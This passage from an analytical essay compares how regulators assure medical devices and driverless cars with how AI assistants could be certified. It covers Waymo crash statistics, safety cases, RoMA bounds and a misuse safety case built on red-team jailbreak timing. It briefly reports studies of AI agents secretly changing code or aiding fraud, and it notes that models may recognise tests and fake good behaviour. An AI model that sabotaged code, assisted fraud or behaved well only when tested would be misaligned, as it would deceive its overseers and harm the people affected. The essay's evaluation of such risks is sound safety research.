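Butler and Finelli also examine two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls during debugging. In an experiment they cite, programmers removed bugs from a program one at a time, and after the sixth its failure rate was about one in 1,300 inputs. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of the failure rates suggests that the program would be reliable enough after 23 bugs were removed. But testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd, because the remaining bugs rarely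 cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite similar evidence from real products, including some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

The other shortcut is to have three teams write the program separately and take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the chance of a failure in any one hour could be as high as 1%. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

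When failures are very rare, testing is unlikely to reveal that software versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together a thousand times as often as independence predicts, but a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failure.

### What other evidence adds

Littlewood and Strigini use a Bayesian calculation to work out how much confidence an assessor can have after a test without failures. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 hours must therefore have been almost convinced before the test that the program was that reliable.

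Other evidence could justify such strong prior confidence, so they examine the main kinds:

- **A development method with a good record.** If all *n* earlier products of a method succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again for an assessor who starts with no opinion. After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves an 8% chance of failure. To reduce that to one in 1,000, the method would need 998 successes, and each of those products would have to have proved itself extremely reliable in use.
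- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a design has a certain property, such as never waiting forever for a message. But it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong.
- **Small improvements to a trusted product.** This works well for many machines. But some large software systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make them worse as better.

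Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the result is still far too weak to support claims of failure rates near 10^-9. Conservative Bayesian inference does not solve this problem, because assessors still need evidence for their prior beliefs.

One option is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. Under guidelines for British nuclear power stations, designers were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety equipment. This is more honest than accepting an unproven figure, but it works only where a simple backup can make the situation safe. A reactor can be shut down, but an aircraft in flight still needs something to control it.

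### Miles needed to match human drivers

Human drivers' safety record is a natural benchmark for regulators to use for driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match it. The years in the table assume a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without such an event, to show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher | Miles to estimate the same rate to within 20% | Miles to show that a car 20% safer than humans really is safer |
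|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million figure comes from the rule of three. Estimating the death rate takes far more miles because it depends on counting deaths. An estimate accurate to within 20% needs (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

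Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release through test driving alone. They recommended simulation and other kinds of testing, followed by pilot projects and rules that regulators would revise as they learned more. They expected some uncertainty to remain even after these steps.

### Waymo's record

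Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just under Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Their calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, but Waymo's were not. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault. The requirement rises to 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two.

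Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 5% chance of having no deaths.

It can also be unclear which deaths to count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man in August and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

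The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction works out to about three such crashes instead of 58.

These percentages depend on how Waymo calculates the human benchmark. It uses police records from the same areas, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes, because an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles and comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as dangerous as it is. For crashes with any injury, it assumes that 32% of human crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%, instead of 82%.

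An outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reached a similar result. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. They read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For 2021 to 2024, they counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

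Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. For San Francisco, Waymo also reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash, so they do not contradict each other, but either one alone would be misleading.

The insurers' study is not fully independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, which only Waymo publishes. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

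Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argued in January that the case was unproven. The insurers' study, published six months later, answers this well for ordinary crashes and injuries, but the doubt about deaths remains. Quartz (2026) reports another reservation, that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's data also have little snow.

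Crash counts are also hard to interpret because other drivers are sometimes at fault. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Counting every crash is still fairer than excluding those blamed on other drivers, because a car that brakes strangely can provoke such crashes.

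Waymo's figures also combine all its software versions, since each version alone would have too few miles for a reliable comparison. The combined figures are strong evidence about the service so far, but a new version could be worse, and they would take a long time to show it.

Almost none of these miles came from testing before release. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached about 50 million driverless miles by the end of 2024. It drove about another 50 million between April and June 2026. Regulators therefore had to decide whether to allow the service years before anyone could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers.

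### Dangerous behaviour without a fault

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Nothing in the car had broken, so ISO 26262, a road-vehicle safety standard that deals with faults, would have been little help.

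ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, a topic it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It divides the situations a car can meet into four groups, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. Engineers can test the known dangerous situations directly and change the design. To find unknown ones, they drive on varied roads, simulate random variations of traffic and study accidents. They try to shrink both dangerous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

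The manufacturer decides how small the risk must be and has to justify that decision, for example by comparison with human drivers. For unknown situations, the manufacturer again faces the problem of proving that something is rare.

### Safety cases

British regulators have long required nuclear plants to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its system is safe, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in the explanation.

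UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for vehicles without a human driver. The case must address a long list of topics, from sensor failures to passenger behaviour, and an independent assessor must review it. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the vehicles are in use, that a claim in the case is false. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and does not prescribe particular tests.

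A safety case for a driverless taxi might have hundreds of claims. The table shows one invented example.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city roads, the taxi enters a closed construction site less than once in 10 million miles |
| Argument | It meets a closure about once every 1,000 miles and fails to notice fewer than one closure in 10,000 |
| Evidence for the first figure | Records of 2 million miles with a safety driver, which include about 2,000 closures |
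| Evidence for the second figure | 30,000 simulated closures, all of which the taxi noticed |
| Assumption | The simulated closures are independent of one another and resemble real ones |
| Check in use | Staff investigate every entry into a closed site and review the claim |

By the rule of three, 30,000 successes support an upper limit of one missed closure in 10,000. At one closure per 1,000 miles, that gives a limit of one entry into a closed road or lane per 10 million miles. This arithmetic is sound, so the assessor should concentrate on the assumption that the simulated closures represent real ones. If every simulated closure blocks a lane on an ordinary street, the test provides no evidence about closed motorway ramps.

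Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in June after some of its taxis drove past ramp closures into construction sites. The taxis' low crash rate had not revealed this problem, because such situations make up a tiny share of all miles.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. The safety case's main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. To support that claim, Waymo lists possible hazards, sets criteria for each and assesses the evidence.

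The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, but the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An independent assessor reduces this risk if the company must also disclose unfavourable evidence.

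Uncertainty also accumulates in a long argument. Suppose the top claim depends on ten others, and the assessor thinks each has a 95% chance of being true. If the ten claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 60%. An assessor should therefore ask how confident the company is in the whole argument, as well as in each part.

### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the vehicle standards forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules have two versions because authorities in Europe and Japan approve each type of car before sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars.

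According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must do four main things:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, and have it audited. It must cover the whole life of the automated driving system.
2. Show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The simulations must themselves meet standards of credibility.
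3. Monitor the vehicles in use and report on their performance.
4. Fit each vehicle with a recorder that stores safety data for the authorities.

UNECE's *ADS* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must set out its evidence in a safety case. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told a meeting in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. This is sensible because a car can meet an unlimited variety of situations, and a fixed test would cover few of them. A manufacturer can also design a car for the test itself, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software.

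The rules do set one performance standard. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. This is hard to measure because crash statistics include drunk and distracted drivers. In simulated conflicts, Waymo compares its software with a computer model of a sober, attentive driver. It cannot make the same comparison with crash rates, because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. An authority will therefore have to judge competence largely from simulations and the manufacturer's argument.

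That judgment takes expertise, but the rules require it only of the authority that grants an approval. When Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept another country's approval must have the same expertise, the United Kingdom's representative said they did not. A mistake by one authority could therefore put an unsafe vehicle on the roads of several countries.

Monitoring could reveal the mistake, but only if manufacturers report miles as well as crashes, which the US reporting system does not require.

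## Where these precedents fail for general-purpose models

Regulators can judge devices and vehicles from trials, crash records and written safety arguments partly because these products meet certain conditions. The table lists the seven most important conditions and shows how far each holds for a general-purpose model, such as the assistant in the running example. For each condition, it also gives a narrower claim for which the condition would hold.

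| Condition | Devices and vehicles | General-purpose model | Narrower claim that would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded use | One disease, or driving in mapped cities | Fails outright | One product with one stated purpose |
| Fairly stable inputs | Similar patients and roads from year to year | Fails in part | A stated period, with new samples for later ones |
| Human comparator | Doctors and drivers | Fails in part | A task for which records of human mistakes exist |
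| Agreed measure of harm | Missed diagnoses, injuries, deaths | Fails in part | One kind of harm, with a written rule |
| Few deliberate attackers | Usually true | Fails outright | Access for vetted users only |
| Controlled changes | Major changes need new evidence | Fails in part | One fixed version with fixed safeguards |
| Theory linking tests to later performance | Physics, and some physiology | Fails in part | An average over the traffic that the test sampled |

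### Uses, users and changes

IDx-DR does a single narrow job, so the FDA could judge it from one trial. A general-purpose model is not limited to one job. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) uses AIR-Bench, a collection of harmful requests that covers 314 categories of prohibited help, and people also use assistants for many permitted tasks. A developer could sell a single-purpose version that regulators could judge from one trial, but a good result would provide little evidence about the general assistant.

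An assistant's inputs are less stable than an eye scanner's, though they do not change completely from one day to the next. ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates, for example, often shifted during the life of a single model. A developer can deal with gradual change by drawing a new random sample every week, but this does not help with a jailbreak that spreads overnight.

Regulators have records of how well human drivers and eye doctors perform. But nobody has counted how often human advisers give prohibited help, and no human adviser answers strangers on every subject. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how much harm people would do without the assistant and counts only the harm above that baseline. This could work for any kind of misuse, but for rare disasters the baseline is largely a guess.

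Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also considers how much risk its models add, given that other developers' models already exist. thezvi (2026) welcomes this in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Regulators should be careful with a baseline that includes competitors, because it allows more risk as competitors become more careless.

Stanovsky and colleagues reject the comparison with humans, arguing that the law controls people by holding them accountable and that punishment cannot reform an AI system. That is a good reason not to rely on punishment after the event, but regulators can still compare failure rates where human records exist, and they can still fine the developer.

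The measure of harm is also less settled for general-purpose models. People largely agree on what counts as a death or a missed diagnosis. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four alignment failures by AI agents in simulated high-stakes work. Two of them, secretly changing code and helping users commit fraud, are plainly harmful. A third is coaching whistleblowers, which an employer might call sabotage and a journalist might call a public service. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of AI tests, finds that a rapidly growing number of researchers are concerned about how benchmarks define safe and unsafe behavior. A written rule and a named grader can settle what counts as a failure, but not how much worse a fraud is than an insult. A single rate for all prohibited help therefore combines harms of very different severity.

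Patients gain nothing by fooling an eye scanner, and few people try to make a taxi crash. But a public assistant attracts attackers because they can easily keep trying from home. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which groups abused its models. A claim limited to ordinary users would leave out attackers, the people regulators worry about most, even though they could still use the product. Limiting access to vetted users would do more to keep attackers out, but the product would no longer be open to the public.

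Developers also change their products in ways that customers may not notice. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Until then, a customer could unknowingly receive a different service under the same name.

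Control over changes is still one of the easier conditions to restore. The developer can freeze a version of the model together with its safeguards, and repeating a test of 3 million short conversations costs little compared with a clinical trial. Making sure that every customer gets the tested version is harder.

### The missing causal theory

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers know how speed, acceleration and construction affect the result. One crash test therefore provides evidence about many untested crashes. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that deep learning, the technology behind language models, has no comparable theory. A neural network relies on billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of a request determine the network's answer. Good results on one set of requests therefore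 don't guarantee good results on others. They conclude that assuring the safety of such a model before release is scientifically impossible with current methods.

The main experiment tested whether small changes in wording affect refusals. It used 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, each written in 20 ways that differed in details such as capital letters and punctuation but not in meaning. Eleven open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters answered every version, and another model graded the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score differed by at least five percentage points between the best and worst wording. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 20 points. In a typical model, 11 of 45 pairs of wordings differed significantly, while chance alone would produce about two.

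This is good evidence against trusting a benchmark that uses only one wording, but weaker evidence for the general conclusion. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones. Also, a random sample of real conversations would include different wordings about as often as users type them, so it can put a limit on the assistant's average failure rate even if nobody can explain any of its answers.

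Stanovsky and colleagues point out that developers who keep modifying a model until it passes a benchmark will fit it to that benchmark, even if the test requests resemble real ones. Fresh or sealed samples largely solve that problem. But no sample can show how the model will handle kinds of requests the sample doesn't include, or rule out an input that reliably causes severe harm. A causal theory would help a great deal with those claims, and Stanovsky and colleagues are right that nobody has one.

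Drugs are a useful comparison because regulators often approve them without knowing exactly how they work. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants, as a failure of regulation without proper scientific measurement. The American reforms that followed required more rigorous trials but did not require manufacturers to explain how each drug works. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy, although researchers did not identify the main protein it acts on until 2010. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still disagree about how they cause unconsciousness.

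IDx-DR is an even closer precedent, since it uses neural networks. The FDA accepted a trial in patients like those the system would be used on, without a causal theory of the networks' decisions.

Stanovsky and colleagues overstate how much deep learning differs from drugs and cars. They accept that those products carry some uncertainty, but argue that scientists can revise their causal theory when one causes harm, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. Yet the FDA could restrict thalidomide before anyone understood the harm, and an AI developer can likewise block a dangerous kind of request. The developer does have more trouble knowing whether a fix will also work for similar requests.

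A drug also has a stated use, a fixed composition and patients whose bodies differ within limits, and nobody searches for ways to make it fail. Those conditions let a trial substitute for much of the missing theory. The assistant lacks several of these conditions, so the missing theory is a more serious problem for its developer.

### The two-tier proposal

Because they do not trust benchmarks, Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators sort uses of AI into two tiers:

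- **High risk**, such as medical devices, legal decisions and driverless vehicles. No AI could act by itself, however well it did on tests. A person would have to oversee its suggestions and answer for the result.
- **Acceptable risk**, such as games, spam filters and summaries. Companies would add warning labels like those on cigarettes, and users would decide whether to take the risk.

The proposal would spare regulators from assessing every new model, but it would also ban systems with good evidence behind them. IDx-DR could no longer work without a clinician, and Waymo would have to put people back in charge of its taxis, even though the taxis have a low rate of injury crashes.

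A general-purpose assistant does not fit neatly into either tier, because some customers use it for games and others ask it about chest pain. Stanovsky and colleagues suggest decision trees for models with several uses. Human oversight would still be impractical at this scale. Spending one minute on each of the assistant's 100 million daily conversations would take about 208,000 reviewers working eight hours a day.

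The user could oversee the model instead, which is reasonable when a doctor checks a suggested diagnosis. But this provides no protection when the user wants prohibited help. Warning labels have the same weakness, since they inform the user but not the stranger who receives a fraudulent message.

### A certificate for a stated failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a more quantitative approach than the earlier *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl also co-wrote. They object that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without specifying what failure rate is acceptable or how to measure it. They would divide certification into two stages. First, an authority would publicly set the highest acceptable failure probability and the input domain, which is the range of variations the certificate covers, such as glare on a camera or a change of phrasing. The developer would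 then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate is no higher than that limit.

For the second stage they use an existing method called RoMA, which needs only the network's outputs. It works as follows:

1. Start with an input that the network classifies correctly, and make hundreds of random changes to it within the permitted range.
2. Run the network on each changed input and record the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong answer.
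3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a standard transformation, called Box-Cox, and check again. If they still do not fit, stop without a result.
4. Calculate how many standard deviations lie between the average score and the score that would count as a failure, and use the bell curve to convert this into a probability.

*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) gives an example in which the highest score for a wrong label averaged 0.499 across randomly changed versions of an image, with a standard deviation of 0.059. A score above 0.6 counted as a failure. That threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% of random changes would cause a failure.

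An extension, gRoMA, repeats the process for many inputs in one category and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, which puts a limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value.

### The assumption of a bell curve

The bell curve lets RoMA assign a probability to failures that never occurred in the test, but this is an extrapolation, like the straight line through the highest-scoring prompts described earlier. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the failure threshold is about six standard deviations above the average score. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually only a little over three standard deviations above average, so the check in step 3 cannot show whether the curve is right near the threshold.

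Suppose one random change in 100,000 triggers a separate flaw, and all other scores follow a bell curve that implies one failure in a billion. A test of 1,000 changes has a 99% chance of missing the flaw. If the test misses it, the certified failure rate would be 10,000 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that a narrow but catastrophic weakness could lead to false certification in this way.

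Scores also often fail the check for a normal distribution. When Levy and Katz tried RoMA on 10,000 small images of animals and vehicles, fewer than 13% had normally distributed scores before the transformation. After it, the method gave a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. The estimated failure rates are also far above one in a million. RoMA's ranged from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats. The later *gRoMA* (2023) reports robustness scores of 99.52% to 99.91%, which correspond to between one failure in about 200 and one in about 1,100.

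The evidence on language models is narrower still. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) tested two versions of a 110-million-parameter model that labels sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality check even after the transformation. The resulting estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the true failure rates, but those rates were above 5%. Ordinary random sampling works well at such rates, so this accuracy is little evidence that the method can estimate the rates of rare failures.

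They also compared RoMA with an exact method on networks small enough for both, and the results agreed to within one percentage point. This is reassuring for a network that fails on 10% of inputs, but one percentage point is ten million times a limit of one in a billion.

### The braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate their certificate with an automatic emergency brake that uses cameras to detect pedestrians. In their example, the regulator takes aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among three causes: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The risk from each cause is how often it occurs multiplied by the chance of failure when it does, and the total risk is the sum of these. The developer then runs gRoMA on images of pedestrians and gets a certificate if the bound is below the limit.

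This is a clear account of how certification could proceed, but it reports no measured failure rate for any braking system. Levy and Perl leave a full test on a real system to future work. Three problems would arise in such a test:

- **The units do not match.** The limit is per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates a probability per changed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the regulator would need a rule for converting one into the other.
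- **The method starts from images that the network already classifies correctly.** A pedestrian whom the system misses in perfect conditions would not count as a failure.
- **The margin of error is too wide.** If the scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 quintillion images to support a limit of one in a billion with 99% confidence. For the assistant's limit of one in a million at 95% confidence, it requires 1.5 trillion conversations, compared with 3 million by the rule of three.

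*gRoMA* reduces the number by assuming that scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, which again relies on the bell curve. Levy and Perl themselves call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative". The aviation precedent is also weaker than they suggest, because aircraft manufacturers leave software faults out of the calculation that supports the one-in-a-billion limit.

### Attacks outside the certificate

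RoMA deliberately leaves out attacks. It treats changes to an input as accidents, like scratches on a lens, so its certificate does not cover people who search for an input that makes the model fail. That may be acceptable for a brake, but for the assistant it would exclude many of the conversations most likely to produce prohibited help.

RoMA also requires a fixed list of possible answers with a confidence score for each, whereas a general-purpose assistant can write any text. A developer might be able to use RoMA on a filter that labels requests as harmful or harmless, but attackers would choose their wording to get past it. Levy and Perl say their framework does not solve the problem of general-purpose models.

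The first stage is more useful than the second. If an authority fixes the acceptable rate before the test, the developer cannot choose a limit to suit the result, and anyone who repeats the test can confirm or refute the certificate. Levy and Perl also require a new certificate after every material update. These rules don't depend on RoMA, so a regulator could keep them and test a random sample of real traffic instead.

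### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case can combine evidence that no single test provides. Clymer and colleagues wrote an example for a hypothetical assistant at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models. Its main claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm from one class of misuse above a set threshold. This is a different claim from the one in the running example, since an assistant could meet it despite many minor failures. The argument has four main parts:

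1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice attacker would need to know. A red team measures how long it takes to get each answer past the safeguards, and the developer adds time for account bans.
2. The developer estimates how many novices try each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. It does this for a world without the assistant and for one with it.
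3. The developer keeps testing after release. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, it must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
4. The safeguards stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

The second part uses the red team's results to estimate harm. Suppose a novice with an unprotected assistant needs ten weeks for a 2% chance of success, and getting past the safeguards adds 20 weeks, so the same chance now takes 30. If only one novice in ten would persist that long, the expected number of successful attacks could fall by as much as 90%.

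The calculation also shows how quickly the developer must act. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the risk crosses the threshold three months later. The one-month deadline is therefore short enough, but this conclusion depends on the example's invented figures.

Much of the case rests on judgment. In four places, the only evidence listed is "expert assessment", including for whether the harmful requests are representative and whether the estimates in the second part are cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues call the second part a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also argue that models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. This was easier to assume in May 2025 than it is now, because models now recognise most conventional tests.

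The method suits only some kinds of harm. Clymer and colleagues consider attacks that take a novice more than two weeks, which gives the developer time to react. A fraudulent letter takes only one request, and they say the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do significant harm.

### Whether the safeguards stay on

The weakest step is the claim that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence is the developer's own commitments and the statement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. The case does not consider that the company might switch them off by accident.

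The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records could not reveal the problem.

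Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but the search could have missed something, and the company said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere.

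A small gap of this kind could make the claim in the running example false. Suppose the assistant gives prohibited help in one of every 1,000 conversations without its filters and in one of every 10 million with them. If a faulty setting turns the filters off in one of every 500 conversations, the overall rate is about two in a million, twice the developer's limit. Tests run with the filters on would never show this. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

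Published arguments about real models have had other weaknesses. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published with an independent review by METR, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's models was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risk from models that could automate research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that this risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

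METR did not review the part of the February report that the filter gap affected. That report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk, and Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at the time from "very low" to "low". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not when thezvi wrote about it. Anthropic instead had one of its own models check the draft, with access to internal documents. The model's review took 24 minutes and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticism fair but still published the report.
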